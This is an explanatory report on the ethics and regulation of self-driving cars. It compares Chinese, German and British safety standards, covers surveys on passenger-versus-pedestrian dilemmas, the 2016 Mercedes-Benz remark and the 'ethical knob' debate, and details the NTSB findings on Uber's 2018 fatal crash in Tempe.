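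On the day the guidelines came out, Wang Qiang, who heads traffic management at the Ministry of Public Security, said that no car on the Chinese market truly drove itself, according to MLex's *China tightens rules on connected vehicles amid safety, ethics overhaul* (2025). Robotaxis don't contradict this, because companies sell rides in them, not the cars themselves. A name that exaggerates what a car can do misleads buyers and is also a safety problem, since a driver who believes it may stop watching the road.

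The guidelines are ethical guidance, not a statute. They were issued by the ministry responsible for science. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, which approves vehicles for the market, has far more power over carmakers. It has since drafted China's first mandatory safety standards for advanced self-driving systems, which are planned to take effect on 1 July 2027. S&P Global AutoTechInsight's *Mainland China drafts mandatory safety standards for autonomous driving systems* reports that level 3 cars would have to carry out a risk-reducing manoeuvre on their own and record data.

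Inspectors can check those engineering requirements, but a duty to show great respect for life is much harder to enforce. The requirements can still help enforce the duty, because investigators with a good recording of a crash can find out whether the car acted to reduce the harm.

### Britain's careful and competent driver

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act became law on 20 May 2024. Before a car may drive itself on public roads, the transport secretary must decide whether it passes a "self-driving test", which requires that it be designed to travel autonomously and be able to do so safely and legally. The Act leaves the meaning of "safely" to a separate statement of safety principles, which must aim to make the cars at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and the roads safer than they would be without the cars.

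British law already judges human drivers against a "careful and competent" standard. That standard is higher than average driving, because the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. Suppose that such people do 10% of the driving and cause 40% of the harm (invented figures). Everyone else then causes 60% of the harm over 90% of the distance, about a third less per mile than the average. A car only slightly safer than average would therefore fall well short of the British standard.

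The British government took years to settle on a safety standard for self-driving cars. In 2022 the Law Commissions, which advise on legal reform, described three options: as safe as a careful and competent driver, as safe as a driver who never causes a crash through their own fault, or safer than the average driver. Everyone they consulted wanted self-driving cars to be safer than human drivers in general, but they disagreed beyond that. When the previous government proposed the careful and competent standard, 56% of respondents supported it and 39% opposed it.

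The Department for Transport published its draft principles in *Automated vehicles* (June 2026). The Act would have allowed a higher safety standard, but the department chose one equivalent to that of careful and competent human drivers. It argued that nobody had defined a higher standard, that a draft UN regulation also uses equivalence, and that extra requirements would delay the cars and their safety benefits. Some respondents had called the standard unambitious for a machine that never gets tired.

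The department also rejected a numerical target, such as a set percentage fewer collisions than human drivers. Early fleets will be too small to prove that they have met one. If a careful driver caused one serious injury every 20 million miles, a fleet would need about 60 million miles without a single one to show, with 95% confidence, that it was no worse. A hundred cars that each drove 50,000 miles a year would take 12 years. (The injury rate and the fleet are invented, but the difficulty is real.)

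Britain's draft describes how the car should behave. Its ten principles include obeying traffic law and the Highway Code, responding early to hazards, adapting to the weather, behaving predictably and driving only in the conditions the car was designed for. Officials can test all of these before a launch. The Dutch vehicle authority is considering a similar approach, with a benchmark based on drivers good enough to start training as driving examiners.

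The department assumes that cars which behave like careful drivers will be as safe as careful drivers. That inference is plausible for people, whose failures we understand fairly well, but less certain for software, which might handle a hundred junctions perfectly and then misread something that no human would. The department accepts that self-driving cars may introduce different risks, and the Act requires it to report on the fleet's performance every year. Those reports may provide stronger evidence, but only after the cars are on the road.

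Under Principle 6, cars should make roads safer for everyone and avoid "any disproportionate increase in risk to any group of road users". This is close to the demand for fair exposure that ethicists make, but it allows a group's risk to rise if the increase is not judged disproportionate. In the earlier example of two car designs, the one with the fewest injuries overall raised injuries outside the car from 40 to 45. An ethicist who insisted that no group be worse off would reject that design, while a minister could decide that a 12.5% increase was not disproportionate.

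Under Principle 7, self-driving cars should show consideration for those most at risk, including children, older adults and disabled people. Driving more carefully because of someone's age is different from using age to choose whom to harm in a crash. A car can slow down near a primary school without treating a child's life as worth more than a pensioner's.

A regulated company must ensure that an authorised car continues to pass the self-driving test. On journeys where nobody in the car could take over, a licensed operator has general responsibility for any problems.

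By December 2026, Britain had a law and a safety bar, but the principles its minister will use to apply them were still a draft. The consultation closed on 9 September, and ministers plan to put the final version before Parliament in 2027, according to BIBA (2026), the British insurance brokers' association. Future Transport News' *UK launches consultation on safety principles for self-driving vehicles* reports that the government launched a pilot programme in May 2026 to gather evidence from real roads.

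### Four questions for three countries

| Question | Germany | China | Britain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whose life counts? | Everyone's, ahead of animals and property | That of people inside and outside the car | Everyone's, with no disproportionate extra risk for any group |
| May age decide who is hit? | No, by law | The duty to minimise harm leaves this open | The draft has no rule on it |
| Who answers for harm? | The vehicle's keeper, through insurance, and the manufacturer if the product is at fault | Usually the human driver up to level 2 | The company behind the car, or a licensed operator |
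| How safe is safe enough? | Less harm than human driving (the commission's rule) | Draft mandatory standards, planned for 2027 | At least as safe as a careful and competent driver |

The Moral Machine's clusters are a poor guide to these governments' rules. Germany banned the use of age by law, although it belongs to the Western cluster, which had a stronger preference for sparing the young than the Eastern one. China had one of the weaker preferences of any country, so if governments followed their people's answers, Germany would be more likely than China to let age count. Britain is in the same cluster as Germany, but its draft has no such ban.

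Legal tradition explains the German rule much better. Moral theories disagree about age. A utilitarian might save the person with more years to live, while a follower of Kant would refuse to compare lives. In a book that Hölzer reviews, Paulo and Kirchmair use human rights to settle such disagreements, and the right to equal treatment counts against using age. Germany's constitution and a famous court ruling already supported the same conclusion.

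The German commission also departed from public opinion by refusing to let a car sacrifice one person to save several, when most people would save the larger group. Paulo and colleagues report that in Bigman and Gray's second study, 81.6% of participants still wanted to save more lives when they could choose equal treatment. Hölzer believes that the figures are reversed and that 81.6% chose equality. Paulo and colleagues are probably right, because only 39.7% chose equality on this question in the first study, and the second study's new wording made equality less popular on other questions.

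Britain's approach also comes from law, since it applies a standard that courts already use for human drivers to machines. In China, one ministry issues broad ethical guidance and another sets technical standards, which reflects how the government is organised more than anything the survey measured.

Industrial policy has a clearer influence on how quickly cars reach the road. The bill before the Deutscher Bundestag in 2021 justified national legislation by the lack of harmonised international rules. According to the Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages, that lack still appears to be the biggest obstacle to wide use five years later, because manufacturers can't sell enough cars in Germany alone. EU-wide approval covers level 4 cars only in small series of up to 1,500. Mercedes-Benz and BMW had approval for level 3 systems but announced in early 2026 that they would drop them,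 citing high costs and weak demand.

German companies now want faster approvals. Bitkom's *Rechtsrahmen für autonomes Fahren zukunftsfest gestalten* (2026), a position paper from the digital industry's association, argues that companies should not need what amounts to a new approval each time they extend a service to neighbouring streets, as long as the type of service and the safety concept stay the same. That is reasonable for similar streets, but someone still has to check that they are similar, preferably not the company that wants to expand.

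In Britain, commercial considerations affected the safety bar itself. The Department for Transport favours international standards partly because they lower the cost of entering the market, and it listened to companies that called a higher bar unrealistic. That doesn't prove that profit took priority over safety, because delay can lead to deaths too. Suppose cars that meet the lower bar cause 20% less harm than the human drivers they replace and could start in 2028, while cars that meet a higher bar cause 40% less but could not start until 2031. With fleets of equal size, the lower bar would prevent more total harm until 2034, after which the higher bar would prevent more.

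Starting with the lower bar and raising it in 2031 would be better than both. The Act allows this, since it requires safety equivalent to "or higher than" that of a careful driver. The case for raising the bar will grow, as Paulo and colleagues suggest in a more general argument. Once most cars drive themselves, people will forget the crashes that human drivers caused and judge the machines by the crashes that remain.

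## Should the car protect its buyer? The purchase dilemma and the Mercedes-Benz remark

The German, Chinese and British rules all protect people outside the car, but none specifies how much extra risk a passenger must accept to protect them. Manufacturers still have to decide that, and their customers are the people inside, so this decision is an obvious place to check whether profit distorts the ethics of self-driving cars. A manufacturer could favor its customers through passenger priority, a design that protects the people inside even when this causes greater harm to everyone else.

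### Six surveys of American buyers

*The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* (Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan, 2015) reported six online surveys of 1,928 Americans and appeared in *Science* in June 2016. In the first survey, 76% of 182 participants thought it more moral for a car to sacrifice its one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. When asked how companies should program cars, on a scale from 0 (always protect the passenger) to 100 (minimise casualties), participants gave a median answer of 85.

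Approval of sacrificing the passenger depended a good deal on how many lives it would save. In the second survey, an average of 23% approved when it would save only one pedestrian. So most participants had no moral objection to a car that saves its passenger when the numbers are equal, but they objected when doing so would kill several people.

In the third survey, 259 participants imagined riding with a family member and rated how likely they were to buy each kind of car. The median rating was 19 out of 100 for the car that would sacrifice them both and 50 for the car that would protect them, so the typical participant was undecided even about the protective car. A median of 19 means that at least half of the participants rated their likelihood at 19 or lower, not that 19% would buy the car.

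The fourth survey shows the conflict most directly, because the same people judged the same car in three ways. For each judgment, they divided 100 points among several kinds of programming. Programming that kills the passenger to save ten people got a median of 50 points for morality and 50 for use in other people's cars, but only 33 for a car they would buy themselves.

A law could remove the temptation by requiring every car to minimise casualties, but participants disliked that too. In the fifth survey, average support for legally enforcing the sacrifice was below the midpoint of the scale in every scenario, even when the sacrifice would save ten people. In the sixth, 393 participants rated how likely they were to buy a self-driving car, and the median was 59 without such a law and 21 with it. Bonnefon and colleagues concluded that regulation may be necessary but may backfire. If it deters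 people from buying self-driving cars that would have prevented other crashes, the delay in adoption could cause more deaths than the rule prevents.

The participants were online workers who earned 25 cents each, and in 2015 hardly any of them can have ridden in a self-driving car. Bonnefon and colleagues warn that the gap between 59 and 21 reflects opinion on a very new issue and may not last. The surveys also described a passenger's certain death, and the dilemma weakened when Krügel and Uhl asked about small everyday risks instead. The answers are good evidence of how people would react to an advertisement for a car that might kill them, but much weaker evidence of how they would react to a car that only leaves cyclists more room.

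### The same question in Japan

Morita and Managi (2020), in *Autonomous vehicles*, compared Japanese consumers with the American participants and concluded that the same dilemma may arise in Japan. They also estimated what people would pay for a self-driving system. The average was lower than American estimates and too low for the cars to win a meaningful market share.

In an earlier paper, *Causes of Social Dilemma* (2019), Morita and Managi analysed 14,829 answers to a Japanese version of the third American survey. Participants imagined a car on a bridge that could either hit ten pedestrians or plunge into the river with everyone inside. On average, they rated the plunge as somewhat more moral (59 out of 100), but said they were slightly less likely to buy a car that would do it (39) than one that would protect them (42).

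Respondents were split fairly evenly, which these averages don't show. About 37% were more likely to buy the protective car and 32% the self-sacrificing one, while 14% rated the two equally and 17% gave both a zero. A company could find customers for either. But the dilemma remains: among people who thought the sacrifice more moral and preferred one car to the other, 39% preferred the car that would save them.

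Americans were keener on the protective car when they imagined travelling with family, while the Japanese averages showed no significant change. According to Chen, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Milestones in Autonomous Driving and Intelligent Vehicles*, Morita and Managi attributed this difference to culture. But when Morita and Managi adjusted for age, income and other characteristics, Japanese participants also rated the protective car nearly 3 points higher with a family member on board, and about 4 points higher with a co-worker. People in both countries probably react in the same direction, but with different strength.

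An earlier proposal for overcoming the dilemma was to emphasise how much safer self-driving cars would make everyone, passengers included. Morita and Managi's most surprising result was that people in Japan who expected the cars to prevent many accidents were considerably more likely to buy the protective car, and no more likely to buy the self-sacrificing one. They did rate the sacrifice as slightly more moral. Perhaps people who trust the car are more convinced that it would really kill them. Or they may feel that a selfish setting does little harm if it will hardly ever be used. The survey can't separate these explanations, and everything it measured accounted for only about 8% of the variation in people's answers.

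### What the Mercedes-Benz manager said

Companies have good reason to avoid this subject in public, but Christoph von Hugo, a Mercedes-Benz manager responsible for driver assistance and active safety, discussed it at the 2016 Paris motor show. Taylor (2016), in *Save the driver, says Benz*, quoted him on what a future self-driving car should do if it can save only one person for certain: "Save the one in the car." According to Motor Authority, the magazine *Car and Driver* published similar remarks on 7 October. Morris (2016), in *Mercedes-Benz’s Self-Driving Cars Would Choose Passenger Lives Over Bystanders*, reported in *Fortune* that the cars would do this even if it meant sacrificing pedestrians.

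Daimler, which then owned the brand, replied that the magazine had misquoted its manager and left out some of his words. Jalopnik's *Now Mercedes Says Its Driverless Cars Won't Run Over Pedestrians* reprinted the company's statement. Daimler said that neither programmers nor automated systems had the right to weigh human lives, and that it had never decided in favour of a car's occupants. It added that choosing one person over another was illegal in Germany. It said it aimed for the highest possible safety for all road users, would follow the law and what society accepted, and wanted its cars to avoid such situations.

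The claim of a misquotation is hard to accept in full. Besides Taylor, Auto Express' *Mercedes autonomous cars will protect occupants before pedestrians* carried the same remark at greater length, with von Hugo's reason for it. He argued that a car might sacrifice itself for people outside, but "you don't know what happens to them after that", whereas you know the car can save the people inside.

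That reason makes the remark less callous than the headlines suggested, because von Hugo was talking about certainty, not about whose life is worth more. But always choosing the most certain rescue is still a poor rule. Suppose a car can either save its one passenger for certain and kill three pedestrians, or sacrifice the passenger and give each pedestrian a 60% chance of surviving. The second option saves 1.8 people on average, but the rule would have the car save the passenger. A car will also nearly always have more information about its own passengers than about anyone outside, so the rule would favour passengers in practice, even if nobody intended that.

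The correction doesn't explain what the car would do when it can't protect everyone. Jalopnik thought either answer would have hurt the company. Putting occupants first would make a luxury brand sound willing to run down people who can't afford its cars, while putting others first would mean telling buyers that the car might kill them. Von Hugo made a better point when he said that 99% of the engineering work goes into preventing such situations.

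The episode is weak evidence that profit displaced ethics, because von Hugo was describing future cars, and neither the interview nor the correction shows how Mercedes-Benz had programmed anything. It is better evidence of pressure against putting passengers first, since the company disowned that priority within weeks of it making headlines.

### What sharing the risk costs the passenger

In ordinary traffic, a car can protect other people without sacrificing its passenger's life. In the 683 simulated scenarios of *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics*, the car that balanced everyone's risks took on 7.5% to 8.7% more risk than a selfish one, and each of the other road users faced 8.4% to 22.3% less. Most of the scenarios were at a T-junction, and the rest were on a highway or where lanes merge. In one example, the selfish car turned left ahead of an approaching vehicle, while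 the balanced car stopped to let it pass.

The results varied with how well other road users could predict the balanced car's movements. Its passengers lost little time, since it covered only about 1% less distance at the T-junction.

The simulation calculated a risk score, which combines the chance of a collision with its severity, so these figures don't mean that 8% more passengers would die. The other vehicles kept to fixed paths whatever the car did, whereas real drivers might brake for it or learn to push in front of a car that always gives way.

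Illustrative numbers in this range show how the social dilemma works. Suppose everyone is a rider and a bystander equally often, and the risk in each role is 1.00 when all cars put their passengers first. If all cars instead share the risk between riders and bystanders, a rider's risk rises to 1.08 and a bystander's falls to 0.85.

| Your car | Everyone else's cars | Your risk as a rider | Your risk as a bystander | Total |
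|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passenger priority | Passenger priority | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| Shares risk | Shares risk | 1.08 | 0.85 | 1.93 |
| Passenger priority | Shares risk | 1.00 | 0.85 | 1.85 |
| Shares risk | Passenger priority | 1.08 | 1.00 | 2.08 |

Everyone's risk is lower if all cars share (1.93) than if none do (2.00). But your risk as a bystander depends on other people's cars, so your own choice changes only your risk as a rider. Whatever others do, not sharing lowers that risk by 0.08. If every buyer reasons this way, everyone ends up with a risk of 2.00.

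The common gain is only 3.5%, and it disappears with the least favourable figures from the simulations. A rider's risk would then rise to 1.087 and a bystander's would fall only to 0.916, for a total of about 2.00. Even with the original figures, someone who spends more than about 65% of their time around these cars as a rider would lose by sharing, while someone who never rides in one would gain the full 0.15.

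### Who pays for harm outside the car

A company that cares only about profit will prioritize passengers if buyers pay for their own safety and the company doesn't have to pay for anyone else's. In *The Ethical Knob*, Contissa, Lagioia and Sartor (2017) expect market pressure to push manufacturers that way, because the passenger chooses which car to buy or rent.

Liability can change the company's choice even if it covers only part of the harm to outsiders. Suppose avoiding one unit of risk in the table is worth $1,000 a year to whoever would bear it. A buyer would then pay up to $80 a year more for passenger priority, but that design would do outsiders an extra $150 of harm a year. If the manufacturer or the owner's insurer has to cover more than about 53% of that harm (80 divided by 150), sharing becomes the cheaper design.

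Taylor reported in 2016 that Volvo and Audi had promised to take full responsibility for collisions that their self-driving cars cause. A company that keeps such a promise has to count a pedestrian's injuries among its own costs. But it may not have to count the injuries of someone who steps into the road illegally, because the car may not be at fault.

Insurance can pass the same costs on to owners. A selfish setting should carry a higher premium, as Contissa and colleagues suggest, because it makes injuries to other people more likely. In the example, a surcharge of more than $80 would make a selfish setting a bad buy. But the insurer would have to know how the car weighs risks, and a manufacturer whose software learned to drive from data might struggle to explain that.

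Concern for reputation deters carmakers most effectively from openly putting passengers first. Buyers can't see the weights in a cost function, so a company that wants to charge extra for a car that favours its passengers has to advertise the fact, and everyone else sees the advertisement. Such a message can provoke outrage, as the Mercedes-Benz remark did. A company that says nothing avoids the outrage but gives buyers no reason to pay more. It might still favour passengers quietly, because they write reviews and may buy from the company again.

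If the law required the same setting in every self-driving car, no manufacturer would lose customers to a rival whose cars favored their passengers more. But buyers could still refuse to switch to self-driving cars and keep driving themselves.

### When a stricter rule costs lives

Feess and Muehlheusser (2022), in *Autonomous Vehicles*, built an economic model of this problem. A regulator sets how strongly self-driving cars must protect their passengers, and drivers then decide whether to adopt them. Once a crash is unavoidable, the best rule is to do the least harm overall. But that rule discourages people from giving up more dangerous human-driven cars. In the published version, they conclude that the regulator must set passenger protection rather high to get people to adopt self-driving cars.

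A simplified calculation shows how this can happen. If a share $a$ of driving switches to self-driving cars, total harm is

$$H = a \, h_{\text{self-driving}} + (1-a) \, h_{\text{human}}$$

where each $h$ is the harm if cars of that kind did all the driving. In this table the harm from human drivers is 100, and all the other figures are invented as well.

| Rule for self-driving cars | Harm if they did all the driving | Share of driving that switches | Total harm |
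|---|---|---|---|
| Least harm overall | 40 | 30% | 82 |
| Some extra protection for passengers | 42 | 50% | 71 |
| Full passenger priority | 50 | 55% | 72.5 |

Although the first rule gives the best outcome in any single crash, it gives the worst outcome for the country because it leaves 70% of driving to humans. A moderate concession to passengers does better than either extreme. The first rule would have the best overall outcome if at least 49% of driving switched to self-driving cars despite this rule.

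Feess and Muehlheusser found that making the cars safer has no simple effect on the best rule. A safer car prevents more harm each time somebody switches, which is a reason to attract buyers with extra protection. But a safer car is also more attractive even without that protection, so the regulator may not need to offer as much of it. The best rule also depends on how much drivers care about other people and how reluctant they are to adopt the cars.

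The argument for passenger priority depends on how many buyers a stricter rule would put off. The American ratings of 59 and 21 suggest a large number, but those participants were thinking about certain death. If a self-driving car halved a rider's risk compared with human driving, adding 8% to that risk to protect others would raise it from 50% to 54% of the human-driving level. A buyer who understood this would have little reason to stay with a human-driven car, though the Japanese results suggest they might still want the selfish version.

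Liability has a similar drawback. Dawid and Muehlheusser (2020), in *Smart Products*, modelled a single company that chooses how much to invest in safety, when to launch and what to charge, using figures from the American car market. In the model, strict liability, under which the company pays even if it wasn't careless, led to safer cars in the long run but reduced early investment in safety and slowed the spread of the cars. Negligence liability, under which the company pays only if it falls short of a standard of care, encouraged early investment without making the cars less safe in the long run. A legislator who wants manufacturers to pay for harm to pedestrians therefore has to consider the conditions under which they pay as well as the amount.

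### One setting for everyone, or a choice for each owner

Either the law or the owner could set the rule for how a car weighs its passengers against people outside it. The philosophers Gogoll and Müller defend a mandatory setting. As Contissa and colleagues summarise their argument, personal settings would lead to results that society doesn't want, while a common setting that minimises everyone's risk is in people's considered interest. Gogoll and Müller accept that such a car must sometimes sacrifice its own passenger to save more people. The table of shared risks illustrates their case. Owners who choose separately get 2.00, and owners bound by a common rule get 1.93.

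Contissa and colleagues propose an "Ethical Knob" instead, with which a passenger could choose an altruistic, impartial or egoistic mode. A finer version lets the passenger give their own life a weight $x$ between 0 and 1, and an outsider's life the rest. If swerving endangers the passenger and staying on course endangers the outsider, the car swerves when

$$x \, p_{\text{passenger}} < (1-x) \, p_{\text{outsider}}$$

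Here each $p$ is that person's chance of dying. Suppose a passenger chooses 0.6, swerving would give them a 50% chance of dying, and staying on course would give a pedestrian a 90% chance. The car compares 0.30 with 0.36 and swerves. If the pedestrian's chance were 70%, the car would compare 0.30 with 0.28 and stay on course, although a car that valued both lives equally would still swerve.

Contissa and colleagues' main argument is legal. The excuse for people who kill to save their own lives, as in the German shipwreck case, may not cover a programmer, who is in no danger. With a knob, the person who chooses is also the person whose life is at stake. They think the knob could also make the cars easier to sell, because manufacturers would face less liability and buyers could follow their own convictions.

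Owners might choose a very selfish setting. At 0.95, the car would kill a pedestrian for certain to spare its passenger a 10% chance of death. Contissa and colleagues doubt that this would be legal, and want each legal system to decide how much selfishness is acceptable. A manufacturer whose knob allowed an illegal setting would share the liability. But a legal limit on the knob is itself a mandatory rule, and owners only choose within it. The two sides then disagree mainly about how wide the range should be. Pedestrians have a strong interest in keeping it narrow, because they don't choose the setting.

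*No Ethics Settings for Autonomous Vehicles* rejects both proposals and argues for no ethics settings. That is attractive for dilemma scenarios, where a car can brake as hard as possible. It doesn't work for ordinary driving, because a car distributes risk whether it turns left ahead of another vehicle or waits for it, even if nobody calls that choice a setting.

*Autonomous Vehicles and Ethical Settings* describes a compromise in which the law would require default settings. The idea draws on research into how the presentation of options influences people's choices. Defaults could achieve much of what a strict mandate would, since people tend to stay near a starting point, as the Moral Machine's sliders suggest. If most owners left their cars on a setting that shares risk, the few who chose selfish settings would do limited harm, and buyers who fear being sacrificed would have less reason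 to keep driving themselves.

The dispute rests on the assumption that the car's owner rides in it. A robotaxi, however, belongs to a company, which may face claims from both passengers and pedestrians. If the company had to pay all these claims in full, giving up passenger priority to share the risk in the earlier example would add $80 a year to its passengers' claims and take $150 off everyone else's, saving the company $70.

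## Uber in Tempe, 2018: a fatal test drive and the design choices behind it

Before a company can sell robotaxi rides, it has to test its cars on public roads, among people who are neither its customers nor its employees. On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona. It was the first recorded pedestrian death in a crash with a self-driving test car.

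The car was a Volvo XC90 to which Uber had added its own sensors and software. The software did all the driving, but an operator sat behind the wheel to watch the road and take over in an emergency. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates accidents without assigning legal blame, reconstructed the crash from the car's data and cameras. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) gives this sequence:

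| Seconds before impact | How the software classified Herzberg | Path it predicted for her |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane next to the car's |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and unknown object by turns | Along the next lane and standing still by turns |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
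| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Standing still, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Into the car's path |

Herzberg was walking steadily across the road throughout, and the sensors picked her up from about 107 metres away, while the car was doing 44 mph (71 km/h). Software needs at least two positions to work out how something is moving, but Uber's software discarded the earlier positions each time it changed its classification of her. It then treated her as a new object that was standing still. When a classification lasted long enough to build up a history, the software assumed that a vehicle or bicycle in a lane would travel along that lane.

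At 1.5 seconds before impact, the software planned to steer around Herzberg, but at 1.2 seconds that was no longer possible. It then suppressed braking for one second. With 0.2 seconds left, it sounded an alert and planned a gentle slowdown. The operator turned the wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph, and braked 0.7 seconds after.

The operator's phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip. She was looking down towards the phone for 34% of the time the car was moving, and she looked down 23 times in the last three minutes. Her final glance began 6 seconds before impact and lasted about 5 seconds. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had 2 to 4 seconds to react and could have prevented the crash.

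Herzberg had a high level of methamphetamine in her blood. Signs where she was crossing told pedestrians to use the crosswalk, about 115 metres away. But a brick pattern on the median beside the crash site looked like a footpath, and the city later replaced it with rocks.

### No provision for jaywalkers

Uber's software could recognise pedestrians, but it didn't assume that someone away from a crosswalk might cross. It could predict such a crossing only from the person's movements, and only if it kept classifying them as a pedestrian, which it never did with Herzberg.

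The NTSB records no reason for this gap. Developers build prototypes in stages, and prediction is simpler if the software assumes that people cross only where the law allows. But Uber knew the assumption was false. Its training course for operators included motorised dummies that stepped into the road, and operators told investigators that they routinely met jaywalkers. Uber's cars had driven this route about 50,000 times.

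A missing feature is normal in an unfinished system, but it becomes dangerous when nothing else makes up for it. Uber was testing at up to 45 mph, by day and at night.

### False alarms and missed hazards

Uber told investigators that it held back sudden braking because of false alarms, in which the software detects a danger that isn't there. A car that brakes hard for no reason may be hit from behind. The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* lists 37 crashes and incidents involving Uber's test cars in self-driving mode over the previous 18 months, and in 25 of them another vehicle rear-ended the test car. Sudden braking may not have caused all of these collisions, but the worry was reasonable.

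How readily a car should brake depends on how bad each mistake is. If braking for a real hazard prevents harm $H$, and braking for a false one does harm $F$, the car should brake when the probability of a real hazard exceeds

$$p^* = \frac{F}{F+H}$$

If $H$ is 1,000 and $F$ is 1, the car should brake even when there is only a 0.1% chance that the hazard is real. If the designers raise $F$ to 10, the threshold rises to about 1%, and the car ignores some hazards that it would otherwise have braked for. Deciding what to count in $F$ is a value judgement. A rear-end crash clearly belongs there. A passenger's discomfort matters too, but very little compared with a life.

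Waiting one second before braking reduces false alarms, because many disappear when the software checks again. But Uber's software waited only when gentle braking was no longer enough, which is when a delay matters most. It also did not warn the operator that the wait had begun.

After the wait, the software braked hard only if that would avoid the crash completely. Otherwise it slowed down gently. Uber's design in effect ignored how severe an unavoidable crash would be. It treated a crash at 18 mph as no better than one at 39 mph, although a pedestrian is far more likely to survive the slower crash.

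Rough arithmetic shows what this cost. When the software recognised the emergency, the car was about 22 metres from Herzberg and moving at 19.3 metres per second. Braking at once at the software's limit of 7 metres per second squared would have left an impact speed of

$$\sqrt{19.3^2 - 2 \times 7 \times 22} \approx 8 \text{ metres per second}$$

or about 18 mph. But Uber also limited how quickly the braking force could build up. With that limit in place, the car would still have hit her at around 30 mph, so removing the one-second wait would not have been enough by itself.

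The NTSB accepted that briefly delaying a manoeuvre may be reasonable in an unfinished system. It objected to combining that delay with a design that did not brake when braking could only make a crash less severe, because the combination relied entirely on the operator to intervene.

### The brakes that Uber switched off

The Volvo came with automatic braking that could detect pedestrians, but Uber's system turned it off whenever the software was driving. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of how Herzberg crossed the road, assuming perfect sensors. With its braking system on, the simulated car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. A carmaker's simulation of its own product deserves some suspicion, but Thatcham Research in Britain recreated the crash with a real car and a dummy, and the car either avoided the dummy or slowed down considerably.

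In the simulation, Volvo's brakes came on 1.4 seconds before impact, only 0.2 seconds before Uber's software recognised the emergency. Earlier recognition therefore explains little of the difference, which comes mostly from how each system responded.

Uber and Volvo both gave technical reasons for the shutdown. The two sets of radars used the same frequencies and might have interfered with each other, and the brakes had no way to decide between conflicting commands. These problems were real, but the companies had solved them by the time testing resumed nine months after the crash. Until then, Uber could have driven more slowly or made its own emergency braking as good as the system it replaced.

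### One operator instead of two

Until autumn 2017, each Uber test car carried one person to watch the road and another to record the software's mistakes on a laptop. Uber then gave both jobs to the person at the wheel, after installing a tablet that made recording simpler. The company told the NTSB that this change let it put more test cars on the road. Business Insider's *Uber removed the second backup driver from its self-driving cars* reports that two employees could now cover twice as many miles, and that a safety driver emailed concerns to Eric Meyhofer, the head of the self-driving unit.

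A second person in the car might have noticed Herzberg, and would have discouraged the operator from watching television. People are poor at supervising machines that seldom fail, a problem known as automation complacency. The operator had driven this loop 73 times in self-driving mode, and she had last needed to take over 19 minutes before the crash.

Uber filmed each operator but rarely checked the recordings. Between April 2017 and February 2018, it caught 18 operators breaking its rule against using phones. The policy called for dismissal, but nine of them received extra training instead. So the company knew that operators were looking at their phones, and it had just removed the second operator, who might have stopped them.

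### Deadlines, demonstrations and warnings

*Uber's self-driving cars were struggling before Arizona crash* (Wakabayashi, 2018), a *New York Times* article, drew on 100 pages of internal Uber documents. In March 2018 Uber was struggling to reach its target of 13 miles between operator interventions in Arizona, while Waymo reported nearly 5,600 miles in California. The companies drove on different roads and may have counted interventions differently, but these differences are unlikely to explain a gap of more than 400 to one.

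According to Boing Boing (2018), which quotes the same investigation, Uber's new chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, had considered closing the self-driving unit. The Arizona team saw his planned visit as a critical chance to show progress and wanted to give him a ride without human intervention.

The most serious allegation is that Uber turned off emergency braking partly to impress Khosrowshahi on a ride planned for about April. Business Insider attributed this to employees and internal documents. Slashdot's summary of the outlet's reporting, *At an All-Hands Meeting, Uber CEO Said The Company Deserves Some Fault*, also describes pressure on engineers to tune the car for a smoother ride before a year-end demonstration.

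The official investigators recorded only technical motives. Uber explained early on that it wanted to reduce "erratic vehicle behaviour", according to the NTSB's preliminary report, quoted by Just Auto. That phrase could mean dangerous swerving, an uncomfortable ride or both, so it fits either account.

Robbie Miller, a manager in the testing operation, warned executives and lawyers by email five days before the crash. A car "was damaged nearly every other day in February", he wrote, according to SiliconANGLE's *Email reveals Uber execs were aware of safety issues before fatal crash* (2018). That rate is far higher than the NTSB's count of 37 incidents in 18 months, which covers only cars in self-driving mode. Miller also complained that the company had not promptly investigated some incidents, including one in which a car drove along a sidewalk, according to Smart Cities Dive. He proposed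 putting a co-driver back in every car, Leftlane News' *Uber manager warned top brass of safety problems days before fatal accident* (2018) reported.

The email shows that executives had received a clear warning before Herzberg died. But Uber had removed the second operator months earlier, so the email can't show what managers knew at the time. Khosrowshahi later told staff that "we have screwed up", according to Business Insider's *We have screwed up*.

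### Arizona's permissive policy

Arizona wanted to attract self-driving car companies and placed few requirements on them. The governor's 2015 executive order told state agencies to support testing. It required proof of insurance and a licensed operator who could direct the car if necessary, but companies didn't have to apply for permission or explain how they would manage the risks. A new order, signed 17 days before the crash, required companies to confirm in writing that cars with nobody inside met some basic conditions. It added no special safety requirements for cars with an operator, like Uber's. In one document, Uber gave a "favorable regulatory environment" as a reason for testing around Phoenix, according to Dailymotion's *Uber’s Self-Driving Cars Were Struggling Before Arizona Crash*.

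California, by contrast, already required a permit, operator training and prior testing under controlled conditions. These rules might not have saved Herzberg, since California also allowed a single operator. But an official who had to approve a testing plan could have asked how Uber made sure that operator kept watching the road.

The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision as contributing factors and traced them to an "inadequate safety culture". The self-driving unit had over 1,000 employees but no safety plan. It also had no dedicated safety manager, so its head of operations did that job as well, without experience in safety management. The NTSB's *Operations Factors Group Chairman’s Factual Report* notes that the company's general values, which included "We do the right thing. Period." and "We make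 bold bets", guided safety instead.

The board also blamed Herzberg's crossing and Arizona's insufficient oversight. The governor suspended Uber's testing eight days after the crash, but by late 2019 the state still let other companies test the same way Uber had.

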